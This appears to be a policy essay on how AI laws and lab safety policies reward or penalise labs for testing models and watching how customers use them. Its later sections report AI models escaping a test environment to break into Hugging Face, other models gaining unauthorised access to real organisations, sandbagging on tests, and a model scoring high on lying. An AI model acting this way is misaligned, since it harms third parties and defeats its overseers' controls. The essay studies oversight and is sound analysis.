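The Commission has since begun to limit exclusions that exist only on paper. On 19 May 2026, about three months after its original deadline, it released draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Such guidelines do not bind the courts.

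Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a lab presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The lab would then have the full duties of a high-risk provider.

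Banning a use in the terms of service would not be enough to avoid the duties if the lab's overall presentation, examples or product positioning promoted that use. For example, a lab could not avoid them by forbidding hiring decisions in its terms while its website showed a recruiter using the model to rank candidates.

That is a real limit, but the Commission would compare the lab's documents with one another, not with what customers do. A lab whose terms, advertisements and manuals all rule out hiring would seem to pass even if many of its customers were recruiters and it had never checked. The draft also makes disclaimers more valuable, because a lab that omits them risks having its whole system classed as high-risk. Cautious labs will probably exclude high-risk uses in all their materials. This would lose them business, since they could no longer advertise to HR departments, and some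 may decide to accept the duties to keep those customers.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that the user, by deciding what a general-purpose system is for, defines its intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. On that view, a lab that wrote nothing about high-risk uses would have to cooperate with the toolmaker but would not become a high-risk provider. The Commission's reading fits the Act better, because the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends.

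The draft does not explain what "clearly specified" means in Article 25(2). The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and Schnurr says they need to settle what form a disclaimer should take, where it should appear, and whether the lab has to back it up with technical safeguards. The safeguards question matters most for what labs know, because a lab that had to detect and block requests to rank job applicants would learn that some of its customers were sending them.

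### Colorado rewrote its law before it took effect

Colorado passed its first general AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024. It required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This amounts to a constructive knowledge standard, under which a developer could not defend itself by saying it hadn't looked for a foreseeable risk. Developers also had to tell deployers how they had evaluated a system for discrimination, which would have been awkward for a developer that had done no evaluation.

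The 2024 law also tied a duty to what a developer knew. A developer whose own testing showed that a deployed system had caused discrimination, or probably had, would have had 90 days to inform the state's attorney general and the deployers it knew of. The law therefore required developers to take care in general terms, but testing, one of the best ways to do so, could trigger a duty they would not want.

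None of this ever applied. The legislature delayed the law until June 2026, according to a budget analysis by its staff (Armstrong and Vivek, *SB 26-189*, 2026), and then replaced it. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of care and requires documents instead. A developer must give deployers a statement of the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data "to the extent known", the tool's known limitations and risks, and instructions for monitoring and human review. The word "known" appears four times in the bill's list and "reasonably foreseeable" never appears, so a developer that has never tested its tool for bias can truthfully report that it knows of none.

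The rule on updates is stricter. Developers must notify deployers of any update they know, or reasonably should know, is likely to affect how the tool performs in its intended use. A developer therefore cannot avoid sending the notice by not testing the update. The legislature chose not to apply this "reasonably should know" standard to a tool's limitations.

### The hiring tool in Colorado

The new law applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions about employment, housing, credit and a few other important matters. It covers the hiring tool because ranking applicants counts as material influence. The retailer is the deployer and the toolmaker is a developer. Whether the lab is also a developer depends mainly on how it has described and sold its model.

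The Colorado General Assembly defined developers to include companies that make a component, but only if they designed, marketed, documented or otherwise meant it for use in a covered automated decision tool. A lab that sells a model for general use and forbids hiring decisions probably does not qualify. Two exemptions protect it further. An earlier developer no longer counts as one when an unrelated company changes the system's intended or contracted use. And even a company that designed or marketed its component for automated decisions is not a developer if someone builds it into a covered tool without the company's "actual knowledge".

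The law also has an exclusion aimed at language models. It covers technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to inform them, make recommendations or generate content, provided that no one has contracted, advertised, configured or intended it for use in an important decision that the law covers. The technology must also have an acceptable-use policy that "prohibits generated content to be used in a consequential decision". The 2024 law had a similar exclusion, but it ended if the technology actually became a substantial factor in such a decision. The new exclusion depends instead on the technology's purpose and its acceptable-use policy.

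A written policy alone probably does not take a hiring tool outside the law. The text refers to technology not configured or intended "by a person" for these decisions, and the toolmaker is a person who has configured the model to rank applicants. On that reading, the policy keeps the lab's ordinary chatbot outside the law but not a hiring tool built with it. A court could also conclude that software that sends a shortlist to a recruiter is not communicating with consumers.

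The limits on liability give the lab more reliable protection. Rejected applicants cannot sue for breaches of the new law's rules, but they can still sue for discrimination under existing state law. The court must then divide the fault between developers and deployers. The Colorado General Assembly made a developer liable in such a case only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a manner "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for by the developer". If the lab neither sold the model for hiring nor described it as suitable for that use, it is not liable under that section, though it may be under other state laws.

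The same section limits how far companies can shift blame by contract. A term that makes one company cover another's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts is "contrary to public policy and void", though insurance remains lawful. This helps preserve the toolmaker's incentive to test. Otherwise, it could make every retailer promise to cover its losses, and would then bear little of the loss itself.

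The ban has an exception that follows the same pattern as the rest of the law. A developer is exempt if a deployer used its tool in a way the developer never intended, marketed or contracted for, and the developer met its documentation duties. A lab that forbids hiring uses and meets those duties can therefore keep a clause that makes its customers pay if the lab is sued over a hiring use.

### When asking a customer makes the lab worse off

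Under the Colorado law, a lab that clearly prohibits using its tool for important decisions can check what customers do with it without much legal risk. The documentation duties can begin when a developer "becomes aware" that customers are using the tool for such decisions, but only if they do so "in a manner consistent with the intended and contracted uses". A use that the contract forbids does not meet that condition, so discovering it does not start the duties. The main risk would come if the lab discovered a recruiter using the tool this way and kept serving it, because a plaintiff might then argue that the lab had come to intend the use.

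The two laws give a lab the clearest reason not to ask how customers use its model when it has no prohibition in place. Suppose it markets the model for "workforce analytics", and some customers use it to plan shifts while others use it to rank job applicants. The lab can claim the exemption for components as long as it does not actually know that anyone has built a ranking tool. If it asks and a customer says yes, it may become a developer, which must supply documents, keep records for three years and bear a share of the fault if the tool discriminates.

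A court might still find the lab wilfully blind, but SB 26-189 does not define actual knowledge, and the *Global-Tech* test would be hard for an applicant to meet.

Labs so far have little to fear from the attorney general under the new law, whatever they know. Only the attorney general can enforce the documentation duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the office must normally give a company 60 days to fix a fixable problem before taking action. It can skip that step if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, which is another small advantage of not knowing. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the attorney general's department to write the rules, and Armstrong and Vivek expected only a minimal number of new court cases. They also report that in April 2026 a federal court ordered the attorney general not to start enforcing the 2024 law or any amendment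 to it until the rules were finished and the court had ruled in *X.AI LLC v. Weiser*.

Those rules are unlikely to settle the questions that matter to labs. The attorney general must adopt two sets by 1 January 2027, one on what deployers tell people after an unfavourable decision and one on people's rights to correct their data and have a human review the outcome. The attorney general may also clarify other parts of the law, such as when a tool "materially influences" a decision. But the law doesn't require a rule on when a lab actually knows what a customer has built, or on what a lab must do to support a ban on certain uses.

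### Is it fair to let labs rule out uses?

The case for these rules is that a lab cannot police every use of a general-purpose product. Even a lab that read its customers' prompts could not always classify them. Schnurr describes a company that licenses a chat assistant for all its staff. Some people in HR use it to summarise CVs, and others use it to compare candidates. The AI Act leaves unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. Colorado's law generally covers ranking candidates if the ranking affects the outcome, but generally doesn't cover summarising for a human reader. To tell whether the law applies, the lab would have to know how the company makes its hiring decisions, which prompts are unlikely to reveal.

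Making every supplier responsible also has drawbacks. Schnurr warns that if the duties are excessive or uncertain, suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk fields at all, and that society would lose most where AI could do the most good, as in medicine. Duties meant for hiring tools could also spread to ordinary digital services whose owners don't know that an AI agent is using them.

A disclaimer can also be useful. A lab that has never tested its model on CVs ought to warn people not to use it for hiring. A toolmaker that takes the warning seriously will look for a supplier that has done the tests and is willing to share them.

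These are good reasons not to hold a lab responsible for every misuse, but weaker reasons for letting it keep its protection when it has made no enquiry at all. Neither law makes the protection depend on asking customers what they are building. A lab could ask business customers this when they sign up, without reading anyone's conversations, and it would catch a company whose only product is a recruiting tool. Some customers would lie, but a lab that had asked would have a better claim to have acted in good faith.

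In the testing condition from the previous section, a disclaimer that works reduces *s*, the lab's share of the harm, to zero for the uses it rules out. The test for bias then has no legal value to the lab, but it doesn't hurt the lab legally either, because a bad result doesn't create a duty to fix anything. This describes the finished chat system in the EU and, roughly, a lab with a clear prohibition in Colorado. Colorado's exemption for components works more like the knowledge trigger in the previous section's example.

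Both laws give labs a reason to disclaim uses, but only some of their provisions give labs a reason to avoid learning what customers do. Under the AI Act, a lab mostly has no reason to care either way, and Article 25(4) could bring it the information unasked if the Commission does not adopt an opt-out that depends on awareness. Colorado's exemption for components puts a lab that asks at a disadvantage, but it matters only to labs that seek employers as customers and neither forbid using their models for hiring decisions nor openly sell them for that purpose. A lab can easily leave that group by prohibiting this use in its terms, and most lawyers would presumably advise it to.

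## Do duties tied to dangerous capabilities discourage testing for them?

A lab can rule out hiring uses in its terms, but it can't use those terms to remove a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems without human help. Many labs have promised extra safeguards for models with such abilities, and several laws now build on those promises. Labs usually find out whether a model has a dangerous ability by testing for it. If a lab owes the safeguards only once a test shows the ability, a poor test that misses it can save the lab money.

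### How a weak test postpones a safeguard

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer promises new safeguards. Amazon, for example, promises safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Keeping such a promise may mean tighter security, filters that also block some legitimate customers, or a later release.

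A test may not show everything a model can do. The model may refuse a dangerous question it could answer, or fail a task because the testers gave it too little time or no search tool. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation, and it takes skilled people and a lot of computing power. A lab can therefore run a real test, report the score honestly and still miss the capability. Seven of the nine policies with thresholds commit the developer to eliciting the model's full capabilities. METR found no such commitment in the other two, from xAI and the coding company Magic.

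The table uses invented numbers to show the lab's expected costs for tests and safeguards, leaving out any harm. A model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous capability, the safeguards cost 20 and any test costs 3. A good test always finds the capability if it is there, and a weak one finds it half the time.

| Rule | No test | Weak test | Good test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are due only if a test shows the capability | 0 | 6 | 9 |
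| Safeguards are due unless a good test rules the capability out | 20 | 23 | 9 |

The first rule is a knowledge trigger, so a lab pays less if it learns less. The second rule makes a good test the cheapest option, because only a good test lets the lab avoid safeguards that the model may not need. The second rule works only if someone other than the lab decides what counts as a good test. If the lab could pass off a weak test as a good one, it would pay 6 under either rule.

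### Triggers a lab cannot avoid by not looking

Some duties depend on a fact the lab already knows. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A lab has to plan and pay for that computing power, so it can hardly claim not to know the amount. Article 52, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*, then requires the lab to notify the Commission. California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserve most duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

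Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, however. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for these models, assumed the extra duties would fall on about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They also suggested exploring thresholds that take capability into account. That could focus the law on the more dangerous models, but if regulators relied on the labs' own scores, labs would again have a reason to test badly.

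A compute threshold also settles only who has to test. Which safeguards the lab then needs still depends largely on what it finds.

### What the laws require labs to test

The European Union's AI Act makes testing itself compulsory for the most powerful models. Article 55, *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires their providers to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025.

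The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to signing it and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply.

Signatories must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The code also regulates the quality of the tests:

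- Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the people likely to misuse it could.
- They must guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.
- They must have adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks.
- Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the lab has searched and found none.

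A signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests missed something. This comes close to the second rule in the table, since a lab with poor tests should need a wider margin. The lab chooses its own thresholds and margin but has to justify them to the AI Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese news report on the start of enforcement, notes that the AI Office can now also run its own evaluations of a model, order changes and impose fines. According to Mätzler, the office's first requests for information included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of the most powerful models.

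One exemption in the code does reward low scores. A lab can skip the outside evaluators if its new model scores no higher on light benchmarks than an already assessed model, and the lab has no other reason to think the new model is riskier. The code limits the exemption by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and another safety margin.

California's law leaves the choice of tests to the lab. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds and checks whether its models have reached them. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also follow its own framework, so a vague framework is safer for the lab than a precise one. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, based on tracking by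 the watchdog group The Midas Project, reports that Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 that was much thinner than its voluntary policy and attached no binding safeguards to its risk tiers.

SB 53 offers some protection against empty reassurance. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that declared a model harmless after a test it knew was weak would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.

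New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is largely a copy, with a stricter deadline for reporting incidents. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Law | What the lab must test for | When the clock for reporting an incident starts |
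|---|---|---|
| Article 55 and the code | At least the four listed risks, with state-of-the-art methods | When the lab becomes aware that its model was involved; it then has 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, by methods the lab chooses | When the lab discovers the incident; it then has 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks, by methods the lab chooses | When the lab determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one did; it then has 72 hours |

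A reporting deadline that runs from discovery gives a lab with worrying logs some reason to delay drawing a conclusion. New York nearly adopted a similar rule. The governor's memo of December 2025, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would have started the 72-hour deadline only when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. The final text also starts it when the developer reasonably believes one has occurred, so a lab can't gain time by leaving the investigation unfinished. But the deadline still depends on facts the lab has learned, so a lab can avoid triggering it by never reading its logs.

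The code addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell other companies how to report incidents to them. Signatories must also report harm even if they only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model caused it. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although an injured person may still be able to cite it in court.

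### A safeguard that depended on something OpenAI could not measure

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's policy this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the policy's standard.

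OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. It said it had no robust way to measure this ability. Its critics Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. No independent body could settle the dispute before the model's release.

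OpenAI's reading has some merit, because a model with bad aims can do more damage if it can work alone for days. But under that reading, OpenAI has to provide the safeguard only after making a measurement it cannot yet make reliably. Unless OpenAI treats the lack of a reliable measurement as a reason for caution, better research on autonomy can only make the duty apply sooner.

The episode is still a poor example of a lab avoiding knowledge. OpenAI tested the model for hacking ability, gave it a rating that called for more safeguards, and published the admission that started the argument. xAI likewise had a test result and disputed what it required. Its policy barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Gallagher reports that, a week after publishing the policy, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply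 to a model made for coding.

Google's case comes closer to skipping a test. Its policy requires new evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said the older model's evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further safety evaluations before the launch. If it had, it had not published the results.

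### Safeguards for a capability that a lab cannot rule out

Anthropic dealt with uncertainty in the opposite way when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant threshold in its policy was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had crossed this threshold but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore applied its next level of protection, which included stronger security against theft of the model and tighter controls on weapons-related use.

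This is the second rule in the invented example, and it gives a lab a reason to pay for better tests. Anthropic bore the burden of its own uncertainty, while OpenAI reads its own policy as not requiring it to do so.

The rule does not remove a lab's temptation to find its model harmless, though, and can increase that temptation when the safeguard is very burdensome. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing some thresholds could have obliged Anthropic to slow down while competitors continued. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety standards.

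Karnofsky's account is the most direct evidence that labs feel the incentive, because he helped write the rules and had little to gain from admitting it. He describes pressure on how staff interpreted test results rather than a refusal to test. His account also concerns a voluntary policy that Anthropic was free to weaken, and did, whereas a lab can lobby against Article 55 but can't rewrite it.

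### What labs leave out of their published tests

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety results that six developers had published, mainly for models released in 2024. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what someone could do after getting round them, and testing it with them in place shows how well they work. Only one developer reported both sets of results in detail.

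| Developer and model | Published tests without safeguards | Published tests with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No | Brief |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 | No | No |

Meta published only one sentence about weapons, reporting that it had found no meaningful help for malicious actors, and did not say which version it had tested.

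Google's gap looks the most like strategic ignorance. Google published results only for the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, but it let customers fine-tune the model on data of their choice, which Bowen and colleagues say made the safeguards trivial to remove. Anthropic's gap suggests the opposite, because the company published the potentially more alarming results and left out the tests that might have reassured people.

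The pattern does not fit the theory that thresholds discourage testing. OpenAI and Anthropic published the most, and both had policies under which a bad result would bring new duties. DeepSeek and Alibaba published the least, and neither appears in METR's list of developers with such policies, so they had no such duties to avoid. Six developers are too few to prove much, and labs that worry about safety may be more likely both to adopt a policy and to test. The review also covers only what companies published, so some may have run tests they kept private.

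More ordinary explanations account for much of the gap. Labs often train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, so a version without safeguards may not exist unless the lab builds one specially. Methods were also immature. Anthropic did not define how often a "low-refusal" model refuses, and some Meta models that were supposed to have no guardrails still turned down requests. Labs have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker. Haste probably matters too, since a thorough evaluation takes weeks and competitors are releasing models in the meantime. It is not possible to tell from published documents how much each of these contributed.

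Signatories of the EU's code must now give the AI Office a report comparing the model's risks with its safeguards in place to those of the fully elicited model, a comparison that most of these developers left out. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Who tests a model after someone modifies it?

All this testing concerns the model as the lab releases it, but customers can change it by fine-tuning. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The main indicator, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that becomes a provider this way also takes on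 the duties of Article 55 if the original model had systemic risk.

Very few modifiers will reach that level. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a modifier would need more than 10²⁵, the threshold the AI Act uses to identify the most powerful models. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. Modifiers would find it hard to avoid the trigger by not testing, but it measures the size of the change, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model is.

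Below the threshold, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for the modified model. Orrick interprets this to mean that the original lab remains responsible, unless the modifier sells the result under its own name. But modifiers have no duty to tell the lab what they have done. Orrick therefore advises labs to write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. A lab that releases its model for anyone to download has little chance of enforcing such terms, and it could lose the exemptions for open-source models if it adds too many.

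Suppose the maker of the hiring tool fine-tunes a model on a retailer's past hiring decisions. Once the high-risk rules apply, the toolmaker will have to manage the risks of the hiring system. It is unclear whether anyone has to check if the fine-tuning also weakened the model's refusals to help with weapons. The code partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to test how well their safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. A lab can do that before release, without knowing anything about its customers. But it would test only the changes it can imagine, and a customer may remove a safeguard by accident.

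The European Commission defends the high bar in its *General FAQ* as a balance between innovation and regulation. Making every company that fine-tunes a model evaluate it for weapons risks would be excessive. The American laws leave a similar gap. SB 53 counts the computing power used for fine-tuning, but on its face it covers only developers that have used, or intend to use, enough to meet the 10²⁶ threshold themselves.

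### What the law required after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Courtesy Regime*, an unsigned essay from harmoniousdiscourse, gives the sequence of events. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own. OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their capabilities accurately.

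OpenAI was therefore trying to run the kind of demanding test that the EU's code calls for. The accident shows that such tests can themselves be dangerous and embarrassing, which gives labs a reason unrelated to legal duties to test less rigorously.

The essay argues that no law required either company to disclose anything. That is probably right for SB 53. Most of the incidents it makes reportable involve death, injury, or harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The remaining category covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Escaping through a software flaw is not obviously deception. The law also excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit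 this behavior", but a hacking test probably isn't one, so OpenAI could not have relied on the exclusion merely because the models were being tested.

New York's final law would not have helped even if it had been in force, because it defines incidents the same way. The version the legislature passed in 2025 came closer. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, its "safety incidents" included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, if the event suggested a risk of critical harm.

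The essay's claim is less convincing for the EU. The code requires signatories to report serious breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Article 55 already applied in July, although the Commission could not enforce it until August.

OpenAI probably owed the AI Office a report on at least one of the models, because that model was publicly available and the code covers versions of a model with their safeguards removed. OpenAI could argue that the Act does not cover the other model because it was never released. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that this "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". Andrš (2026) quotes the report in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that companies cannot assume that such models are outside the Act. The Commission's FAQ extends the rules to models used in internal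 processes that are essential to a product or that affect people's rights in the EU, but a research prototype might not be used in either kind of process.

It is unclear whether the company filed an incident report. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. But incident reports go to the AI Office and are confidential, so a member of parliament might not have known of one.

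SB 53 and Article 55 required nothing of Hugging Face, because they regulate developers of the most powerful models, not the models' victims. Data-breach laws might have required something of it, depending on what the models accessed.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to harmoniousdiscourse, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. It published the results on 30 July. SB 53 did not require the search, and finding the cases would have started its 15-day reporting period if they had been serious enough to report. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, which might never have come to light without the search.

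## How closely do labs watch how their models are used, and what follows when they find harm?

Anthropic could search its own test runs for break-ins because it had made and kept the records. A lab that wants to know what its customers do may have no records to search, or may have promised not to keep any. Monitoring may also expose the lab to lawsuits. Since 2025, families have sued OpenAI over deaths that they say followed warning signs its safety systems had detected.

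### What reaches the lab

How much a lab could learn about the hiring tool depends on how the toolmaker gets the model.

| Route | What the lab receives | What stays out of its sight |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own app | Whole conversations, tied to an account | What a banned user does through a new account, unless the lab links the two |
| The lab's API | Every prompt and answer, and the name of whoever pays | What the retailer does with the shortlist |
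| A cloud company's service | Often little more than fees and total usage | Prompts, answers and perhaps the customer's name |
| A contract to keep no data | Prompts and answers, for as long as it takes to respond | Any text it could go back and read |
| Published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can download and run) | Nothing | Everything |

OpenAI normally keeps API traffic for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Customers with sensitive data can apply for "zero data retention", under which OpenAI stores none of their text. A lab can still run automatic filters over text as it passes through, and Anthropic's terms let it keep a filter's results even when it can't keep the text. A lab might therefore know that a customer had set off its weapons filter forty times but be unable to read any of the prompts. A customer using the model to rank job applicants would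 not set off any filter unless the lab had built one for that use.

Amazon designed Bedrock, the service through which it sells access to other companies' models, so that the model makers can't see customers' prompts. So a lab that sells through Bedrock depends on Amazon to notice misuse.

AI agents make it harder for labs to track how their models are used. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen the existing gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know. The paper opens with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in Anthropic's office. Claude lost money, sold metal cubes below cost and tried to contact the security team. A later version did much better there, but the improvement didn't carry over to the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, where it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Anthropic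 could watch both trials because it had set them up, but it has no such view of most customers' agents.

### What labs choose to count

Labs study how people use their models, and have found ways to do so without staff reading conversations. Anthropic described its method, Clio, in December 2024. A model extracts the topic and other features of each conversation, software groups similar conversations, and a model describes each group without personal details. Clio discards groups small enough to identify someone, and analysts see the rest. In a sample of one million conversations from Anthropic's app, the largest group, at just over 10%, was about building websites and mobile apps. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines.

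Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, uses the same approach to match conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. In September 2025 the company added a million transcripts from its API. It found that 77% of this business use was automation, in which the customer hands over a task instead of working through it with the model.

The government's list includes the work of human resources staff, so Anthropic has a way to estimate how much of its API traffic is used to screen job applicants without showing anyone a CV. No such estimate appears to be public. It would also leave out toolmakers that buy access through a cloud company, because the transcripts came only from Anthropic's own API.

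OpenAI's main study, written with the Harvard economist David Deming and others and also published in September 2025, used automatic classifiers on about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. It found that 73% of messages were unrelated to work by June 2025. The study covered only consumer accounts and excluded people who had opted out of having their chats used for training and people who said they were under 18. Those choices protect privacy, but they also leave out the business customers that laws on deployers mainly address and the young users who feature most in the lawsuits.

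Labs look for harm separately, with filters and investigators, and publish what they find as case reports. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) summarises OpenAI's February 2026 report, in which the company said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. Its investigators also trace activity outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fraud ring that found targets by replying to their social media posts about golf, often choosing American men in their forties with medical jobs. In August the company banned accounts tied to a scam operation in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

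This is real investigative work, and a lab that wanted to stay ignorant would not pay for it. But the cases don't show how much misuse OpenAI missed. The culprits are also people whom no lab minds losing as customers, and exposing them is good publicity. Exposing a paying business that uses a model to reject job applicants unfairly would be a harder test of a lab's willingness to look for harm.

OpenAI's largest published count of harm, on its *Trust & transparency* page, is 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report such material once they know of it but does not require them to look for it. Under the testing condition, this knowledge trigger should discourage searching, but OpenAI searches anyway because the other terms in the condition easily outweigh it. Software can match known images with little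 effort, and no company could survive a reputation for tolerating them.

Outsiders see only part of what labs learn. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored thirteen developers on how much they disclose. They disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. The average score was 40 out of 100. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls this a significant decline from the year before, although the researchers had also added new questions, some of them about usage. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the biggest labs, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

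The Index measures what companies publish, so a low score could mean either that a lab never looks at how its models are used or that it looks but doesn't publish what it finds. Anthropic, for example, publishes regular studies of usage, but Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists it among six companies that did not submit their own report, so the Index team prepared one. OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted theirs.

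### Which blind spots suit the lab?

Contracts that bar a lab from keeping customers' data suit both sides. A hospital or a bank doesn't want patients' or clients' details on a supplier's computers, and a lab can't be made to hand over text it never stored. In a copyright case in May 2025, a federal judge, at the request of the *New York Times* and other publishers, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not cover API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI fought it on privacy grounds, and its general duty to preserve conversations had ended by that September, but the case had given corporate lawyers a reason to ask for zero-retention contracts.

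Since both motives lead to the same contract, we can't tell from the contract alone why a lab offers it. The details suggest that labs offer it mainly because customers want it. OpenAI makes customers apply and approves them individually, whereas a lab that wanted to know less would offer the arrangement to everybody. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep its filters' results, which would be odd if it wanted no record of trouble.

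A lab that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up far more knowledge of how the model is used. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* lists downstream use among the topics on which open release does not guarantee transparency, and describes DeepSeek and Meta, two major open developers, as quite opaque. Labs have many other reasons to publish weights, such as winning over software developers, and no public evidence suggests that any lab did so to avoid knowing how its models are used.

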